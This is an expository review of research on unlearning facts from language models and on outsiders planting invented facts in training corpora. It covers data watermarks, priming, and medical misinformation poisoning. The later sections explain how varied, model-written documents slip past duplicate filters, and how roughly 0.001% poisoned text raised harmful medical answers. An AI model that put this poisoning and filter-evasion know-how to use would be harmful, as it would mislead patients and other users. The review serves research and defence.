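These experiments vary the questions asked after unlearning. Wu and colleagues asked whether the wording a model originally learned from also matters. They used two sets of invented facts, an extended version of TOFU and Eval-DU+, which has 862 facts about 100 people, such as who someone's father is.

They fine-tuned one copy of each model on a single description per fact and another on three paraphrases per fact. Then they removed some of the facts with gradient ascent or task-vector subtraction, using one of three kinds of text:

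- the exact sentences from fine-tuning
- one new wording per fact
- several new wordings per fact

The researchers measured what remained with wordings that had appeared in neither fine-tuning nor unlearning. They scored each of 24 settings (two methods, three kinds of text, and four combinations of model and dataset) in two ways. By their count, the models trained on paraphrases did as well or better in 44 of the 48 comparisons, and in 39 of 48 when tested on the fine-tuning sentences themselves.

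This is surprising because the paraphrases had also taught the models the facts better, and one might expect a fact that a model can recall in a new wording to be harder to unlearn. In Eval-DU+, Llama 2 gave the right answer under a new wording an average probability of 0.68 after training on paraphrases and 0.47 after training on one description. For Llama 3, the averages were 0.64 and 0.44.

A possible explanation is that varied training leads the model to use the same internal link between subject and answer for every wording, so unlearning one sentence weakens the link for all of them. Training on a single sentence may instead tie the answer partly to that sentence's words, so unlearning a different sentence misses part of what the model learned. This fits the finding by Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues that mixed training brings the internal states for statements and questions closer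 together. Wu and colleagues did not look inside their models, so they have not tested this explanation.

The count of 44 makes the benefit look larger than it is. One of the two scores, plain AUC, doesn't divide by the starting values, so a model that knew more to begin with has an advantage. Paraphrase training won all 24 comparisons on that score. Norm-AUC removes the advantage, and all the exceptions are there. These are the Norm-AUC values averaged over the four combinations of model and dataset:

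| Text used for unlearning | Gradient ascent, one description | Gradient ascent, three paraphrases | Task vector, one description | Task vector, three paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact training sentences | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| One new wording | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Several new wordings | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Paraphrase training raised every average by 0.02 to 0.07. Unlearning with several new wordings helped at least as much in most cases. It also worked better than unlearning with the exact training sentences in all four columns, so a developer who no longer has the original text may lose nothing by writing new descriptions.

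The results also seem to conflict with those of Paul and colleagues, who found that widely repeated claims were harder to remove. But a fine-tuning set with three paraphrases of a claim is very different from a pretraining corpus with thousands of pages that repeat the claim and connect it to many others. Wu and colleagues tested only fine-tuned facts, in models of 2 to 8 billion weights, and left pretraining to future work.

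### Facts that share a passage

Most real facts appear in passages with other facts. A biography of Ilse Marrow might mention her bridges and her home address in the same paragraph, and she may want a model to unlearn only the address.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on three versions of a short biography of each person instead of on separate sentences. Removing selected facts from these models worked badly. On Eval-DU+, Norm-AUC ranged from 0.45 to 0.61 and was mostly close to 0.5, so the models lost the facts they should have kept about as fast as the ones being removed.

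Unlearning with separate sentences about the target facts was no better than unlearning with whole passages, which also contain facts the model should keep. With gradient ascent, the sentences gave values of 0.45 to 0.50, compared with 0.53 or 0.54 for the passages. The extra facts in the passages therefore can't be the full explanation, and the facts must have become entangled when the models learned them. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the models learned to predict an employer partly from the details before it, and something similar may have happened here.

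Two further experiments support this. In the first, the researchers removed everything about 12 people, so that each passage belonged entirely to either the forget set or the retain set. Norm-AUC rose in all 18 settings, by 0.02 to 0.13. In the second, they used the original selection of facts but built the training passages from independent sentences, one per fact. The facts were just as close together but no longer connected in a single account, and Norm-AUC rose by 0.09 to 0.14.

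Wu and colleagues suggest that developers identify details they may later have to remove and put them in separate sentences before training. This is practical for obvious details such as addresses and phone numbers, but it's much harder to predict that someone will object to a sentence about their family in an otherwise harmless article.

### Indirect questions and chains of facts

A model may also reveal a fact while answering a question about something else. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested this with questions that require the model to use a removed fact without stating it. For example, after removing Louis Joseph's French citizenship, they might ask on which continent he was a citizen. They measured forgetting relative to the model's accuracy before unlearning:

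Forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before unlearning)

A negative value means that accuracy rose. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as percentages:

| Type of question | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | RMU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 72.0 | 71.9 | 59.0 | 22.0 |
| Chain of two facts | 82.8 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 33.0 |
| Another name for the subject | 69.1 | 59.9 | 39.8 | 81.6 |
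| Ruling out the alternatives | 33.3 | 31.4 | 34.9 | 81.3 |
| Reasoning backwards from a false consequence | 88.6 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 10.6 |

The hardest type of question varied by unlearning method. Gradient ascent worked slightly better on chains than on direct questions. After NPO or task-vector subtraction, the model kept most of its accuracy when it could reason by elimination. A benchmark with only direct questions and simple chains would miss this remaining accuracy.

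A model that fails the indirect questions may still hold the fact, because damaged reasoning would also make it fail. RMU lowered accuracy on direct questions by only 22% but on two of the indirect types by more than 80%, which probably reflects some loss of reasoning. A control that puts the removed fact in the prompt, as O'Neill and colleagues did with inserted facts, would help distinguish forgetting from damaged reasoning.

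The direction of the question also matters. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) requires a model to fail both when the prompt names the subject and asks for a detail, and when it gives the details and asks for the subject. The model itself generates facts about the subject, as triples and as longer descriptions, and these form the forget set. It generates new triples repeatedly during unlearning, so the method can target details that the first set missed. The paper reports that this removed knowledge of the chosen people while preserving unrelated knowledge.

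*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tested methods for removing a model's knowledge of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Reversed and indirect questions revealed remaining knowledge that direct questions had missed. Most methods also made the model fail on harmless questions that merely contained the word "Challenger", so these models had partly learned to avoid the word instead of forgetting the disaster. Adding harmless questions with that word to the retain set improved most methods.

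### Why similar sentences bring a fact back

Fine-tuning can undo unlearning even when the new text doesn't contain the forgotten facts. Earlier research attributed this mainly to a shared topic, which would mean that text about wizards could bring back facts about Harry Potter. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that sentence form matters more.

The earlier comparison had given related text more training steps than unrelated text. With equal numbers of steps, most of the difference disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text restored about as much of the unlearned knowledge as text about the characters.

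Then they made a cleaner comparison with TOFU. They removed ten authors from a Llama 2 model and tested it with questions that gave an author's birthplace and birth date and asked for the full name. Before the test, they fine-tuned the model on one of two sets:

- **Same topic:** other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born.
- **Same form:** questions asking for the full names of different authors.

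To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another:

Similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer text)

The same-form questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the same-topic questions. With all three unlearning methods, the same-form questions restored more of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-topic questions restored none, while the same-form questions restored names within a few steps.

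Yoon and colleagues explain this by separating an answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name. As unlearning continued, the loss rose faster on the template than on the name. The model had mostly learned not to begin that kind of sentence. Fine-tuning on other authors taught it to begin the sentence again, and it then completed the sentence with the name.

The two sets also differ in direction, which may explain part of the result. The same-topic questions mention the author's name and ask for a detail, while the same-form questions, like the test, give details and ask for a name. Because of the reversal curse, training on the same-topic questions should help little with the test, even though they contain the missing names. Training on same-topic questions that ask for a name would show how much of the effect comes from form alone.

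The proposed remedy is to vary the wording of the forget set. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the questions in many different structures before unlearning, which lowered the questions' similarity to the same-form set from 0.45 to 0.22. The model then suppressed the template and the name about equally. After 50 steps of unlearning, fine-tuning on the same-form questions no longer restored any names.

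Varied wording also did less damage to the model's other knowledge, because the model needed fewer steps to forget. For the authors it was supposed to remember, the average of three scores was 0.31 with the varied forget set and 0.16 with the original. The figures for real authors were 0.49 and 0.40, and general facts showed almost no difference. Even 0.31 is low, so varied wording eases the trade-off but doesn't remove it. This result agrees with the small advantage Wu and colleagues found for unlearning with several wordings.

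### Suppression or erasure?

When an unlearned model no longer states a fact, the fact may be gone from the weights or only suppressed, meaning it is still stored but not used. Yoon and colleagues' relearning test provides some of the best evidence for suppression. The same-form questions didn't contain the forgotten names, so fine-tuning on them could not have taught the model those names, which must still have been in the weights.

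Zhang and colleagues (2025) and Qian and colleagues (2026) each tested six unlearning methods and found that models could often still be made to give supposedly removed answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that information about the removed material remains in the models' hidden states, and calls the result "an illusion of forgetting". ROME and MEMIT edits also suppress old facts without erasing them. Facts that fade during later fine-tuning can still have a raised log-probability.

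A classifier might predict Marrow's profession from other information about her in the model's hidden states, even if the model had lost the fact itself. The best control is a model that was never trained on the fact. If the classifier does equally well on both models, its success is not evidence that unlearning failed.

The same control can show when unlearning goes too far. In Skow and colleagues' tests, gradient difference removed an average of 110.5% of the access when both question and answer were in another language, meaning that the right answers became less likely than in a model that had never learned them. Erasure should return an answer's probability to that model's level, so a probability far below it suggests that the unlearned model is actively avoiding the answer. This could even hint to an outsider that someone had tried to remove the fact.

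Passing these tests is weaker evidence that a fact was erased than failing them is that it remains. The names that stayed forgotten after Yoon and colleagues varied the forget set may have been erased, or they may only be suppressed in a way that this fine-tuning didn't undo. Passing tests with more wordings, languages and kinds of fine-tuning would be stronger evidence of erasure, but no finite set of questions can prove it.

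How much this matters depends on who has the weights. If a company runs the model on its own servers and only wants it to stop giving out an address, suppression that holds across many wordings may be enough. Suppression protects less once the company publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, since even harmless training text can bring the address back. For invented authors, researchers can compare the unlearned model with one trained without them. A company that has to erase a real person's data rarely has such a model, because making one would require full retraining.

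## Facts planted in a corpus by outsiders

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, so anyone who can publish a page may be able to get a fact into a model. A publisher might do this to show later that a company trained on its articles without permission. Others might do it to spread a false medical claim, or to test whether chatbots will repeat one.

A developer who implants a belief controls the whole training process, but an outsider controls only the text they plant. The developer may discard pages that look like duplicates, and the model then trains on a huge amount of other material. Repeating one sentence many times makes it easier for the model to memorise, but also easier for a duplicate filter to find.

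### Watermarks made of invented facts

A data watermark is a signal that owners add to their text so they can later test whether someone trained a model on it. Earlier watermarks repeated random characters or a fixed passage. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, used an invented fact instead. Their main example is Heritage Pie, a dish from Argentina that contains pheasant, okra and papaya. A language model wrote many different documents about the pie. An owner could hide these documents in web pages so that scrapers would collect them but visitors would not see them.

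To choose an attribute such as the country, the researchers had a model list plausible values and picked one at random. The random choice makes a fair test possible. A model that never saw the watermark may still favour some countries for a pie, but it would favour the owner's pick only by chance.

If the owner can see the model's probabilities, the test compares its loss on the watermark fact with its loss on 1,000 controls, such as a statement that the pie comes from France:

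z = (loss on the watermark fact − average loss on the controls) / standard deviation of the control losses

If the watermark's loss is 2.0 and the controls average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, z is −2.5. A model that never saw the watermark would have a z below −1.7 about 5% of the time.

Cui and colleagues trained models with 160 million weights from scratch on 100 million tokens. With at least 256 watermark documents, less than 0.1% of the text, the test detected the watermark at every document length they tried. When the documents were longer, fewer were needed for detection, but length stopped mattering once there were many. Enlarging the rest of the corpus weakened the signal. Wei and colleagues saw the same dilution in much larger models, which memorised inserted text less well when trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

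Watermarks with more independent attributes were also easier to detect, partly because averaging over more attributes narrows the spread of the control losses. If a model learns each of four attributes as well as it would learn one, z should be about twice as large as with a single attribute.

### Why varied wording escapes duplicate filters

Cui and colleagues compared identical documents, paraphrases, separately written documents, and documents in different styles such as news articles and forum discussions. More variety weakened the watermark slightly, but the difference shrank as they added documents.

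This doesn't contradict the benefit of varied biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, because the comparison measured the models' loss on a fixed statement, not their answers to questions.

Varying a watermark's wording helps mainly by getting it past filters. Cui and colleagues tested three filters. The exact filter removes long passages that appear in more than one document. The fuzzy filter removes a document if its edit similarity to another is above 0.8, using the same formula as Yoon and colleagues. The third looks for short phrases that are unusually frequent or unusually hard to predict, as a developer might do to remove watermarks on purpose.

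| Watermark | Exact filter | Fuzzy filter | Unusual-phrase filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random characters, 10 copies | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| One fixed passage, 25 copies | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| 25 different documents about Heritage Pie | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The exact filter removed about half the copies of the fixed passage. The longest phrase that the Heritage Pie documents shared was "The Heritage Pie is a", and no two of them had a similarity above 0.48.

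None of these filters compares meaning. An embedding search might well group the documents about the pie, but it would also group independent articles about any real dish, so keeping only one document per group would discard useful text. Cui and colleagues did not test this kind of filter.

Even small changes can be enough to escape an exact filter. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on books that contained invented sequences of 100 tokens. They then measured how often the model found a planted sequence more familiar than one it had never seen, where guessing would give 50%:

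| Planted text | Correct comparisons |
| --- | --- |
| One copy | 59% |
| Ten exact copies | 90% |
| Ten copies, 4 tokens replaced in most of them | 87% |
| Ten copies, 32 tokens replaced in most of them | 68% |

When the researchers spread the replacements evenly, changing four tokens was enough to evade a filter that looks for 50 matching tokens. The model had combined what it learned from overlapping fragments of different copies.

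This also matters for privacy, because developers remove duplicates partly to stop models from memorising personal data. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) reports that near-copies with 10% of their text changed keep 60% to 80% of an exact copy's effect on memorisation. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of repeated sequences in the Pile, a widely used training corpus, also had at least one near-copy with at most four tokens changed.

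Some newer watermarks don't need an invented subject. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) made small edits that kept the text's meaning but caused randomly chosen pairs of words to appear together more often. They could detect the watermark in a fine-tuned model's output even when watermarked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports that its planted passages remained detectable even if the developer paraphrased all the text before training, because some of them steer the model towards particular topics and a paraphrase keeps the topic.

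### Does a watermark survive later training?

For a more realistic test, Cui and colleagues continued pretraining a finished 7-billion-weight OLMo model on 100 million tokens of ordinary text and 1,000 documents about Heritage Pie. The z-score was −5.4, and it was still −4.6 after they fine-tuned the model on trivia questions.

They then tested the model without seeing its probabilities, as a customer of a commercial service would have to. They asked about each attribute 100 times, and the model answered correctly 76.5% of the time on average, far above chance. An owner could therefore check for the watermark just by asking the model questions.

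The result is good evidence that a watermark can survive fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that it can survive further pretraining, because the researchers added the documents during that stage and did no more ordinary pretraining afterward. Models can forget texts that appear only early in pretraining, so a watermark is more likely to last if the owner's pages are spread throughout the corpus.

### How long planted facts last

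Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) studied how long a model remembers a strange fact after it stops seeing it, in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*. Their first dataset, "Outlandish", had five invented facts with about 200 wordings each. One of the facts was that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago. The researchers inserted these texts while fine-tuning a PaLM model with 8 billion weights on ordinary instructions, then tracked how well it predicted the odd words, such as "Uranus".

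The model still predicted many of these words 10,000 training steps after the last of 200 presentations. It retained some of them even after only ten presentations. Facts that contradicted common knowledge lasted longer than either plausible passages with the same keywords or scrambled versions of the same text.

The experimental conditions were unusually favorable to the planted facts. Most experiments used batches of two texts, so a planted text made up half of any batch that contained it, compared with one sequence in 2,048 in Chang and colleagues' main experiment. The rewording instructions also asked for similar style and grammar, and the test used contexts like those in training. The model might have been able to answer differently worded questions about mammals for a much shorter time.

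### Priming: a new fact in unrelated answers

A planted fact can also change answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this priming, after the psychological effect in which an earlier experience influences a later response. To study it, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, built a larger Outlandish dataset of 1,320 texts. Each of 12 keywords, drawn from four themes (colours, places, jobs and foods), appears in 110 texts that range from true facts to scrambled words.

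The researchers trained a model on one text at a time, putting a copy into each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight. One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water by writing that it was often a muddy brown but could also be vermilion.

They measured the effect with unfinished sentences on the same theme as the keyword:

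Priming score = average over test sentences of [P(keyword) after training / P(keyword) before training]

Suppose the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.0001 to 0.002 in a sentence about sand, and from 0.0002 to 0.002 in one about water. The ratios are 20 and 10, which average to a score of 15. The model would still write the word only about once in 500 tries, so a high score doesn't always mean that users will notice. The researchers also found that the keyword appeared more often in text that a model wrote.

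Priming is a failure of specificity, but this score doesn't require a subject, relation and object, so it also works for ordinary prose. Priming was much weaker when the test sentences had a different theme, such as jobs instead of colours.

Of eight measurements taken before training, the best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword where it appeared in the new text. Training usually caused priming when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It appeared after only three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart.

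A developer could therefore check a new text for unlikely words before training on it. But in the experiments, the researchers already knew which word to watch, and a real document may contain many unlikely words.

It isn't clear why surprise predicts priming. To learn a surprising text, a model has to raise the keyword's probability much further, for example from 1 in 100,000 instead of from 1 in 10, and this larger change might also raise the keyword's probability in other contexts. In PaLM 2, priming rose with memorisation during the first few training steps, but in Gemma and Llama it did not.

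*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) gives a related explanation of why new facts disturb old ones. It treats both as entries in the same store, where each subject has a key, as in ROME. Learning a new fact does more damage to stored facts with similar keys, especially those the model predicted with less confidence, so the model might become more likely to give "Greece" than "Italy" as Milan's country. Similar keys could also explain why priming stays mostly within a theme, but the theory is about forgetting and doesn't cover the effect of surprise that Sun and colleagues found.

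### Making the keyword less surprising

If surprise causes priming, making a text's keyword easier to predict should reduce priming. Sun and colleagues tested this by rewriting the texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword. One of the Outlandish claims is that ripe bananas are vermilion. The rewritten version first describes the banana as a bright red-orange instead of the usual yellow, then names the colour. The claim is just as false, but "vermilion" is now a likely next word because the surprise is spread over several earlier words.

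Training on such "stepping-stone" versions, worded to prepare the model for the keyword, reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama. The models still learned the original text. This training also worked better than plain rewriting with the sentences shuffled or adding consequences of the claim.

However, the score counts only the keyword. A model trained on the rewritten banana text might start describing sand as red-orange, which the score would not count. Also measuring related words would show whether rewriting reduces the leak or partly moves it to other words.

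The researchers also reduced priming without changing the text. After training, they undid the largest 8% of the weight changes, which cut priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96% while leaving memorisation largely intact. They don't know why this works.

In their 2024 experiments, Sun and colleagues had done almost the opposite. Every 500 steps, they kept only the largest 15% of the weight changes and undid the rest. This nearly erased the planted fact but largely preserved what the model had learned from the ordinary fine-tuning data. The fact appeared only occasionally during training, so most of the largest changes probably came from the ordinary data.

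### False medical claims in training text

Some outsiders plant facts to mislead people, and they may need very little text to do it. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, or about 2,000 documents of 500 tokens each. This is close to the smallest amount that Slocum and colleagues could use to implant a belief by fine-tuning. Writing that many documents by hand would take some effort, but a language model can produce them cheaply and word each one differently.

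Unsurprisingly, the benchmarks missed the problem. A benchmark covers so many subjects that a few false beliefs about particular treatments barely affect the total score. To find those beliefs, a tester has to ask about the treatments themselves, preferably in several wordings.

In a more public case, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian Magazine, her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the chatbots that presented the condition as real.

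In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that she used several sources to make the condition, bixonimania, look credible. She also left obvious clues. One paper stated that it was entirely made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. When she described her symptoms, chatbots suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out more common causes and mentioned screens. A peer-reviewed article later cited the condition as real, which gave the claim another source.

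The chatbots may have found the pages through a live web search, so the case doesn't show that they learned about the disease in training. Four pages are also very few compared with the hundreds of documents that Cui and colleagues needed in a tiny corpus. The obvious clues don't rule out training, since most of Slocum and colleagues' false claims took hold despite similar notices. Testing the same models with web search switched off would help separate the two explanations.

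### Checking claims instead of wording

A duplicate filter can't stop someone who writes a new document each time, so a defence has to check the claims in the text. Alber and colleagues checked models' answers against biomedical knowledge graphs, databases that store medical facts as links between concepts. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that this check caught about 92% of harmful answers, though roughly a fifth of the answers it flagged were false alarms.

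The check compares claims, so it should work however an answer is phrased, provided the software extracts the claim correctly. It also works without access to the training data. But it leaves the false claim in the model, so someone who runs the model without the check will still get the harmful answers.

Claims about invented subjects are harder to catch. No medical database contradicts a claim about bixonimania, because none mentions it, so a check for contradictions alone would let the claim through. Requiring support from the database would stop it, but would also flag real discoveries that the database doesn't yet contain.

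*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends that developers and health systems test models with deliberate misinformation and check answers against medical databases. For tools that search the web, it also recommends checking where each retrieved page came from. That check would help with bixonimania if the chatbots found it by searching, because the university listed for the lead author of the bixonimania papers doesn't exist, and neither does its city.
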